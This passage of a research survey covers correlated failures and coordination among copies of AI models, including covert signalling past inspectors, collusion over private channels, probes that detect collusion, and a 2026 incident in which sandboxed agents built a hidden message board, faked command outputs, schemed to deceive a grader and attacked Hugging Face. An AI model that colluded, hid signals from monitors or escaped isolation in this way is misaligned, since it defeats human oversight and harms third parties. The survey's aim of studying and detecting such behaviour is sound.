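Bhardwaj and colleagues' main results concern pairs, and pairwise failure rates do not determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose each of three copies fails on 39% of tasks and any two fail together on 35%, which is close to what the experiments found. All three can then fail together on anywhere from 31% to 35% of tasks, so a majority vote fails on between 35% and 43%. The vote could therefore be better or worse than a single copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues' illustrative estimate of the vote's failure rate is about 37%, compared with 34% if the copies failed independently.

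Running the whole group removes this ambiguity. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies, all four succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. If the copies were independent and each succeeded on about 61% of tasks, as in the main experiment, all four would succeed on 14%. The votes in the two coding studies and the counts from 1986 also come from whole groups, so they do not depend on assumptions about how pairs combine.

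*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the common-shock model to groups of reviewers, treating a component the reviewers share as the source of the shock. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and nine-tenths of those misses come from the shared component, adding more such reviewers cannot lower the group's miss rate below 9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the nine-tenths figure for reviewers from the same model family and did not measure it. The model also treats reviewers with no shared components as independent, which the 1986 experiment gives reason to doubt.

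The experiments cover a narrow range of systems. Bhardwaj and colleagues mainly used mid-sized models, which failed more than a third of the time on two kinds of business task, and the coding studies used short, self-contained programs. The effects may be much larger or smaller for frontier models or longer projects. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also raises the open question of whether an agent that tests another's code needs to run a different model or only needs to work without seeing the first agent's code and reasoning. None of these experiments separates the effects of those two conditions.

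Experiments of this size can reject independence, but they cannot establish it for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical test can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software requires. For instance, if two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, they will fail together on one input in ten billion. A million inputs without a joint failure would only show, at 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 30,000 times the rate expected under independence.

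## Experiments on coordination between model instances

The models in the previous experiments failed together without trying to. Other researchers have given several instances a common goal or a private way to communicate, and measured whether they act together. The results show whether instances can coordinate in ways that inspecting each output would miss, and whether existing measures would detect that coordination.

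### Matching answers without communication

Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. People match far more often than that, because many pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such *focal points*, which are choices that stand out to everyone for reasons beyond the payoffs.

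Copies of one model can match even more easily, since they assign the same probabilities to the same answers. If isolated copies see the same prompt and draw separate random numbers, their answers are independent given that prompt. Two copies then match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

where each p is the probability of one possible answer. If a model answers 50 with probability 70%, 42 with probability 20% and 7 with probability 10%, two copies match 54% of the time. Among a thousand copies, at least 650 will almost always answer 50.

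No reviewer would object to 50 as an answer, but an auditor can predict the joint behaviour of isolated copies without running them together. Running one copy many times on the same prompt gives the probability of each answer, and these probabilities determine the joint distribution for any number of isolated copies. Most evaluations take only one answer to each of many prompts, which is not enough. The method also fails once the copies can influence one another.

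Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice games that other researchers had earlier given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city and three instructions. Under "pick", players simply chose an answer. Under "guess", they guessed what a random partner would choose, and under "coordinate", they tried to match the partner. The score is the coordination index:

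CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players, mⱼ is the number who chose option j, and the sum runs over the options. The index is the chance that two players picked at random chose the same option, so it is a pairwise measure. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index, which averages 1 when players choose at random. If ten players split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options, the index is 32/90, or about 0.36, and the normalised index is 1.42.

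The main comparison used seven open-weight models and ran each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The models' advantage over people was clearest under the "pick" instruction, which did not ask them to match, and narrowed under the other two instructions. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham ones.

This pattern suggests that shared habits account for much of the matching, since an ability to work out what a partner will choose should help most under "coordinate". More reasoning did not help. When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B, it often produced a long argument and then settled on an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a shuffled list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked better, and the models then matched or exceeded human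 scores. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group because their answers varied less.

In another of the games, two models earned almost the same amount but left their partners with very different payoffs. Each player assigns every disk on a board either to themselves or to the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and otherwise both lose a fifth of the value. With k disks, two players who choose at random avoid every dispute with probability 1/2ᵏ. Aharon and colleagues paired two sizes of GPT-oss with moves that people had made in an earlier study:

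| Model | Model's average payoff | Human partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.47 | 18.81 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.53 | 32.03 |

An evaluation of each model's own payoff would rate the two as equal, although the human partner earned 70% more with the larger one.

### Separating coordination from habit

*Measuring out-of-context Schelling coordination capabilities in large language models*, an exploratory forum post by a newcomer to AI safety research, added a control for agreement that comes from habit. In its Silent Agreement evaluation, two instances of a model saw the same two options in opposite orders, and each chose one. In one condition the prompt told them to coordinate, and in the control it did not. The final score is how often the instances agreed when told to coordinate, counting only the pairs of options on which they disagreed in the control. Each of the four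 datasets had about 400 pairs.

Because the orders are opposite, a habit of choosing by position leads to disagreement. If each instance picks the first option with probability a, whatever the options are, the two agree with probability

2a(1 − a)

This is 50% when a is 1/2, but 18% when a is 0.9. A prompt that weakens the preference for the first option can therefore raise the agreement rate without any coordination. The opposite seems to have happened with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Telling them to coordinate strengthened their preference for the first option, and they agreed much less often than chance.

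Among models that answered without reasoning first, only GPT-4.1 Nano coordinated better than chance, and it did so on three of the four datasets. It is probably the smallest model tested, and it apparently succeeded by choosing the more striking option. Models that could reason first coordinated well on pairs of English words such as "drywall" and "virtue". In the control they chose the striking word about 90% to 100% of the time, but when told to coordinate they chose the word that came first alphabetically 98% of the time. Their written reasoning mentioned the alphabetical rule.

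This switch is better evidence of coordination than a high agreement rate, because habit alone would have produced the striking word in both conditions. It isn't conclusive, because the control for these models ran with reasoning turned off, so reasoning itself may explain part of the change. The newest model tested was also Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may be able to coordinate without written reasoning.

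An alphabetical rule works as well for a thousand copies as for two, and each copy's answer is an ordinary word. An auditor could detect the rule by reading the models' reasoning, or by noticing that the same model chooses differently when told it has a partner.

### One copy writes and another reads

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026, preprint) tests whether one model instance can pass information to another through ordinary-looking text. A sender receives two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. A separate instance of the same model reads the descriptions and names the target. The instances share no memory, but they do communicate in one direction, through the descriptions.

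Seven models played the game with 300 pairs of words. Each pair came up twice, with the target swapped, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. A receiver that always chose the same word or the first description would never succeed.

In one condition the sender could write anything, and many senders stated which word was the target. In the other, the sender had to avoid signals that an outsider would recognise as deliberate. A small model, GPT-4o mini, checked the descriptions and marked any that contained such signals as failures. This is a single-output check because it examines only the sender's text, not the receiver's response.

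| Model | Success when the sender could write anything | Success when signals had to pass inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 5% |

Two instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on 92% of pairs through text that passed the inspection. The inspector looked only for overt signals, so a stronger reviewer might have caught more. Some senders, especially DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached their 2,500-token limit before finishing. These cases also counted as failures, so rates below 25% do not mean that the receivers did worse than guessing.

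Shirnin and Kudelya also paired different models. Success ranged from 40% to 83%, compared with 100% for copies of the same model. This comparison overstates the benefit of using the same model, because it used only 30 pairs of words on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. On the full set, gpt-oss-120b succeeded with its own copy only 39% of the time.

The sender and receiver both knew the rules of the game, and the receiver's only task was to find the target. The experiment therefore shows what models can do when asked. Shirnin and Kudelya caution that it is not evidence that models do this without being asked in ordinary work, such as summarising documents or writing code.

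### Ten agents and a hidden total

Riedl looked for synergy using a guessing game that requires copies to differ, unlike a matching game, which they win by being alike. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing. If all ten follow the same search rule, they make identical guesses and the total is always a multiple of ten, so the group keeps overshooting and undershooting unless the target is also a multiple of ten.

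The feedback is a weak channel between agents, because each guess influences the message that everyone receives. Even agents that ignore one another will therefore make related guesses. Related guesses alone don't establish coordination, which is why the comparison with shuffled data described earlier is needed.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to search by halving the range.
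- In the persona condition, each agent also received a description of a fictional person.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what others might guess and adapt their own guesses to complement them.

The agents' behaviour differed more from one agent to another in the persona condition, and even more in the theory-of-mind condition, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both tended to do better (p = 0.014).

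Riedl's main tests of joint structure use pairs and triplets of agents, not the whole group. The test described earlier, based on the group's total error, does not estimate the joint distribution of all ten agents either.

The test on pairs found significant synergy in about 32% of groups, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with theory of mind. However, the conditions that show synergy depend on the baseline. Riedl repeated the test with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two, and compared the results with shuffled data after making one of two adjustments. The table gives the p-values, where a low value is evidence of synergy:

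| Adjustment | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each agent's straight-line trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Remove the behaviour of simulated agents that only halve the range | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The conditions that pass under one adjustment fail under the other. Riedl considers the second stricter and concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups show synergy beyond what independent responses to the feedback would produce. The evidence for this is modest, because even if no condition had any synergy, at least one of three independent tests would give a p-value of 0.025 or lower about 7% of the time.

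The test of the group's total error is also hard to interpret. Only 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined p-value for all groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results are possible if many groups differ slightly from the shuffled data. But the shuffled data may also differ from the behaviour of real agents that do not coordinate, and with hundreds of groups, even a small mismatch could produce a tiny combined p-value.

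### Do pairs explain the group's behaviour?

Riedl's test on triplets measures whether three agents together reveal something that no two of them do. It takes the information that the three agents' current guesses carry about the group's next error, and subtracts the information from the most informative pair:

G₃ = I(three agents; next error) − largest I(two agents; next error)

If the next error depended on the parity of three agents' guesses, G₃ could be as high as one bit, because no pair of guesses would carry any information about the error. In the experiment, G₃ was close to zero in the persona and theory-of-mind conditions. It was slightly positive in the plain condition (p = 0.026), which Riedl attributes to random variation and oscillation.

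Triplets in the theory-of-mind condition predicted the group's next error much better than shuffled data would (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but the best pairs predicted it about as well. An auditor of these groups would therefore have lost little by measuring pairs instead of triplets.

Riedl summarises each group by its median triplet score, which does not rule out synergy in a few triplets. Ten agents form 120 triplets, so if three agents followed a parity rule and the others did not, only one triplet in 120 would have a high score and the median would barely change. The tests also do not show whether four or more agents share information that smaller groups lack.

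Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence require information decomposition, and they use this experiment as their main example of synergy between agents. Riedl wrote the original study, so the experiment isn't independent support for their argument. For groups too large for a full decomposition, they recommend several alternatives, including analysing small subsets and combining the results. They also note that the theory does not specify what counts as a part of the system, which outcome to predict, or how far ahead to predict it.

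A test for synergy can also miss harmful joint behaviour. Riedl and Rosas point out that identical, synchronised parts carry only redundant information. If a thousand copies all choose the same server and crash it, they show no synergy, so their behaviour would not count as emergent by this criterion. An auditor concerned about copies acting alike also needs to measure redundancy.

### A private channel in a cooperative team

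*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, preprint) looked for collusion in teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. In its three tasks, agents schedule hospital patients and move supplies, assign software jobs, or arrange meetings. The agents exchange messages and then act. Each task has a formula for the team's total reward, so the researchers can compare a team's result with the best possible result or with that of a team working normally.

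To see who benefits, they calculate each agent's regret, here the extra reward it could have earned given everyone else's actions. For a suspected coalition,

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the members

If the coalition's members each miss out on 1 point and the others each miss out on 3, the advantage is 2. The price-fixing test described earlier treats high regret as suspicious, because colluding sellers pass up profitable price cuts. In these tasks, a coalition takes the better options for itself, so the warning sign is lower regret among its members than among the others. An auditor therefore has to know what collusion would look like in a given setting before using regret to detect it.

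The researchers then opened a private channel between two agents without telling them to favour each other, and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. In another condition, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. A judge model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with a public channel only | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise their joint reward |
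|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel. The advantage rose with the channel in 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, so 11 or more would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. Each model's result comes from ten random seeds with two runs each, so noise could easily change the direction of a small effect.

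A higher advantage also does not necessarily mean that the two agents colluded. With an extra channel they can exchange more information, and might plan better than their teammates even if everyone could read their messages. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication. A control in which the pair exchanged the same number of additional messages in public would help separate them. In one of their examples, where the agents were not told to collude, one agent privately suggests that the two avoid choosing the same task, which would help the whole team.

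The messages and actions often gave conflicting evidence about collusion, so neither reading messages nor measuring actions can replace the other. Some agents planned to collude but acted normally, while other pairs gained an advantage without sending messages that the judge found suspicious. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in coalition advantage and the change in the judge's rating was −0.24 without an instruction to collude and −0.14 with one.

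The harm also depended on which agents colluded. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to reduce the team's reward even if this harmed them too. When the coalition included the agent that controls shared supplies, the team's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from a normal range of 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.3. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to cause damage, and when they ran on one of the models, the team's regret stayed at 0.07.

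Nakamura and colleagues calculated coalition advantage for agents they had chosen in advance, but an outside auditor would usually have to search for the coalition. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, so some groups will have a high advantage by chance. Most of the teams used a single model, so the results may not apply to teams that combine different models.

Except for the private channel and the "pick" instruction, most of these experiments invite the agents to coordinate or collude, so they are better evidence of capability than of inclination. However, agents in one of the 2026 incidents did coordinate through channels that nobody had intended them to have.

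### Detectors that read several agents' activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tests for a property, such as deception, in a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* applies a probe to each agent and combines the results into a score for the group. This requires access to every agent's activations.

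The best way to combine the scores depends on how many agents collude. Suppose there are 100 agents, and honest agents' scores follow independent standard normal distributions. The highest of 100 honest scores is typically about 2.5. If two agents collude and their scores rise by 4, the highest score stands out, but the sum rises by only 0.8 of its standard deviation. If all 100 collude and each score rises by 0.4, the sum rises by 4 standard deviations, but the highest score is typically only about 2.9. The paper notes that no test is known to be best for every group size and signal strength, and no method was best in all of its experiments.

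Correlation between agents' scores also weakens a test on their sum. If a shared prompt gives honest agents' scores a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the sum for 100 agents is 10.9 times what it would be if the scores were independent (the design effect). A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate would then have a rate of about 31%, and the rise of 4 standard deviations would shrink to 1.2.

Adding up the agents' scores, or taking the highest, finds groups in which one or more agents look suspicious individually. It does not test whether the agents' internal states depend on one another. Some of the paper's other methods compare the activations of different agents, which could reveal a relationship between them.

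The researchers trained their probes on simulated committee discussions in which they told some agents to collude. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on other staged tasks, including a card game in which agents passed hidden signals. In the card game, the best method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, Claude Sonnet read transcripts of the game after seeing examples from the probes' training data, and caught 11 of 20 collusive runs.

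The AUROC figures are for the best of several methods on each model, but an operator would have to choose a method in advance. A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when collusion is rare. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95% of collusive runs and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If 1 run in 1,000 is collusive, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

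The detectors transferred only partly to other researchers' environments, in which agents colluded without being instructed to. In one of these environments, the agents stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had little evidence of it. Operators would most need a detector based on activations in such cases.

One possible explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to collude, which was present in the collusive training runs and absent from the honest ones. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same instruction in situations where they cannot act on it. If the detector still flagged them, it would be responding to the prompt rather than to joint behaviour. Researchers could also test the detector on honest copies that give the same answer without coordinating, because a detector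 that flagged these would be of little use in a deployment with thousands of copies.

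## Incidents and records from deployed systems

Experimenters choose what their agents can share and what goal the agents pursue. Records of deployed systems contain behaviour that nobody planned, but they leave out any behaviour that nobody logged, noticed or disclosed.

### Isolated agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software through a specified vulnerability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact. But they all downloaded software through the same internal package repository, and some discovered they could leave messages there in folder names.

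*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

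Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. In its own technical report, also from August 2026, OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

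The agents soon worked out the answers by another route, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. On 11 July, one agent made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data, and another posted a working copy of the method. According to METR, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The discovery changed the behaviour of almost the whole group, much like a common shock.

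### What one transcript could reveal

Neither METR nor OpenAI sorts its findings by whether they were visible in one agent's transcript or only across several. METR's description of its methods allows a rough sorting:

| Finding | Evidence it required |
|---|---|
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Single transcripts |
| Agents faked the output of their own commands | Single transcripts, at least for the obvious cases |
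| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Single transcripts, then a count |
| One agent directed work by many others | Messages traced from writer to reader |
| Agents gave up their own chances to gather information for the group | Single transcripts for the decision, and several for its result |
| Some conventions arose independently and then spread by copying | The order of events across transcripts |

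The figure of 700 comes from a classifier that METR ran on every transcript. Single-output checks can supply this kind of total, which requires a nearly complete set of transcripts but doesn't require working out which agents influenced which.

To learn how the agents organised themselves, METR had to connect messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it, directly or through others. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the share of all agents on the board that received such assignments is 15% to 49%.

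The agents' attempts to study the grader show why one transcript was not enough. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the grader run. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that would post a message to the board when the grader opened the answer file. Trying this could ruin an agent's result and would not benefit that agent. Early attempts revealed little, so the coordinating agent assigned other agents to recruit volunteers that had almost used up their budgets. With technical help from at least half a dozen agents, one volunteer sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. The message reached the board after the volunteer had submitted its answer, so the volunteer's transcript could not show what the group had learned.

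METR could also distinguish some coordination from correlation. On 9 July, one agent created a folder as a personal mailbox, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents then looked at existing mailboxes and copied them. A record of what each agent had read before it acted can distinguish copying from independent invention, which a count of mailboxes would not.

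Much of the dangerous behaviour was visible without this tracing. In one transcript, an agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The incident is therefore not a case of outputs that look harmless until someone combines them. A closer example is the 2025 espionage campaign reported by Anthropic. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the attackers split their work into requests that each looked harmless.

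OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer, a model that checks another model's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. It also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible given what the transcripts contain. But OpenAI made them after the fact, describes the reviewer tests as preliminary, and gives no false alarm rate. If the monitoring also flags thousands of harmless runs, its alert might not have led anyone to stop the test.

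### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI traces the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package repository as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run could continue. A week later, the repository went offline because of the volume of agent activity. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had started a new board.

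Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as evidence that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages. Staff had evidence of joint behaviour two weeks before the attack but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

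Counting all cases of unauthorised communication between agents equally could also have hidden the problem. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

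### How the selection of transcripts changed the findings

METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

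OpenAI then searched for any agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent, though some matches were only likely. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. If all 99 matches are correct, the exact lower bound at 95% confidence is 95.3%, so the true share could be only slightly above 95%. With the larger set, METR also found that agents had faked command outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

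An auditor who receives a selection of logs in another case can use the same sampling method, drawing messages at random from a shared channel and checking how many trace back to those logs. The method cannot reveal agents that used a different channel, and it provides little evidence about agents that only read messages. METR found some communication in other channels, which it believes was a small minority.

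Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often many millions of tokens, so METR delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another analysis agent review the case, and its review suggested that the first analysis had, if anything, overstated the concern. METR therefore warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how well they coordinated.

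### Counting actions and counting runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a smaller incident from its own cyber tests in July 2026. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 16 actions per 100 runs, but only 8% of runs contained any. The counts could fit either ten runs with about two actions each, or one run with ten actions and nine with one.

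If each action does about the same damage, the number of actions is more useful for estimating the total. The number of runs is more useful for estimating how often an agent goes wrong at all, and the exact 95% interval for that rate would be about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent.

But the runs may not have been independent. Anderson, who works on research strategy for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that instances of Claude Mythos 5 in these tests used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. They also used accounts that other agents had created. The ten affected runs may therefore be fewer than ten separate events, which would make the interval too narrow.

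The unit of counting also matters for the Hugging Face incident. The main message board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files. METR identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages among them. Counting entries would overstate the number of communications more than fifteenfold.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

A single incident refutes the claim that agents meant to be isolated will never act together. Estimating how often they do requires counting both the incidents and the occasions on which one could have happened. METR says only that the ExploitGym runs involved at least tens of thousands of agents, after OpenAI redacted some quantitative details. Even the exact number would not help much, because the 1,200 agents on the board influenced one another. For estimating how often such groups form, they are closer to one observation than to 1,200.

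The number of reported incidents also depends on detection and disclosure:

expected number reported = true number × share detected × share of those disclosed

Reports alone are not enough to estimate how many incidents occurred. Suppose companies report three incidents in a year. If they detect half of all incidents and disclose every one they detect, the true number is about six. If they detect 10% and disclose 10% of those, it is about 300.

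Large, disruptive groups of agents are probably easier to detect. The agents' heavy use of the package repository caused an outage, which led to an investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a breach and after a separate alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Three agents exchanging a few messages might never cause an outage or have a victim who investigates.

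Companies also influence what outsiders can investigate. OpenAI set the dates for METR's study, and the agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

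An incident also does not show what would have happened without the joint behaviour. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single long-running agent probably would not have, but notes that further experiments would be needed to confirm this. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents and agents working separately found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of computation. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to discover the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Comparing agents on the board with those that never found it would therefore exaggerate the board's influence.

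### Patterns across ordinary conversations

Companies that run chatbots can look for joint behaviour in their usage records. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Clio* (2024), which lets analysts study conversations in bulk without reading each one:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
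3. A language model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system removes groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and arranges the rest into broader categories.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engine rankings. No single conversation explicitly broke the company's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. This is a clearer example of misuse that single-conversation checks miss than the Hugging Face incident, but the only public evidence for it is Anthropic's own report.

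Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. The test supports Clio's estimates of how common each topic is, but it does not show how often Clio finds coordinated accounts, or how often it groups unrelated users who make similar requests, such as students with the same homework. To confirm coordination, investigators need other evidence, such as when the accounts were active or whether they share an owner.

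Grouping by similarity works best when many accounts do the same thing. If the accounts each do a different part of a plan, their conversations may end up in different groups, and nothing would connect them. The privacy threshold also hides small groups, even if their members work closely together.

Later work with Clio has mostly measured other things. For example, the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, sorts millions of conversations by the kind of work they involve. The shares of conversations in each category are marginals, so they cannot show whether users followed a common plan.

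### Services that fail the same people

Research on deployed classifiers began to measure joint failures before language models were in wide use. If several employers buy similar screening software, an applicant whom one rejects by mistake may face the same mistake everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022):

homogenisation = observed all-fail rate / product of the individual failure rates

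A value of 1 means that the systems all fail the same people as often as they would if their failures were independent, and a higher value means that this happens more often. In the experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenisation, but building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

The ratio can rise even when every system improves. Suppose three services each fail 20% of people, and all three fail the same 5%. If their failures were independent, the all-fail rate would be 0.8% instead of 5%, so the ratio is about 6. If each service cuts its failure rate to 15% without helping that 5%, the ratio rises to about 15. The people that all three fail are no worse off, so an auditor should report the all-fail rate alongside the ratio.

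*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in commercial services that classify images, speech and text. Across 11 datasets, some inputs were misclassified by every service. When a service improved over time, most of the inputs it newly classified correctly were ones that another service already got right, so the share of inputs that every service misclassified rarely fell. A separate analysis of skin images found racial disparities in the joint results of diagnostic models that did not appear in the joint results of human experts.

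Unlike the incident reports, this study provides rates, because the researchers had every service's answer to every input. But the inputs came from research datasets, so the rates may differ for the services' actual customers. The job application test by Kim, Garg and colleagues extended this work to language models, but it also used a test set instead of employers' decisions. Measuring how often real applicants are wrongly rejected everywhere they apply would require records that follow each person across several employers and a way to tell which rejections were mistakes.
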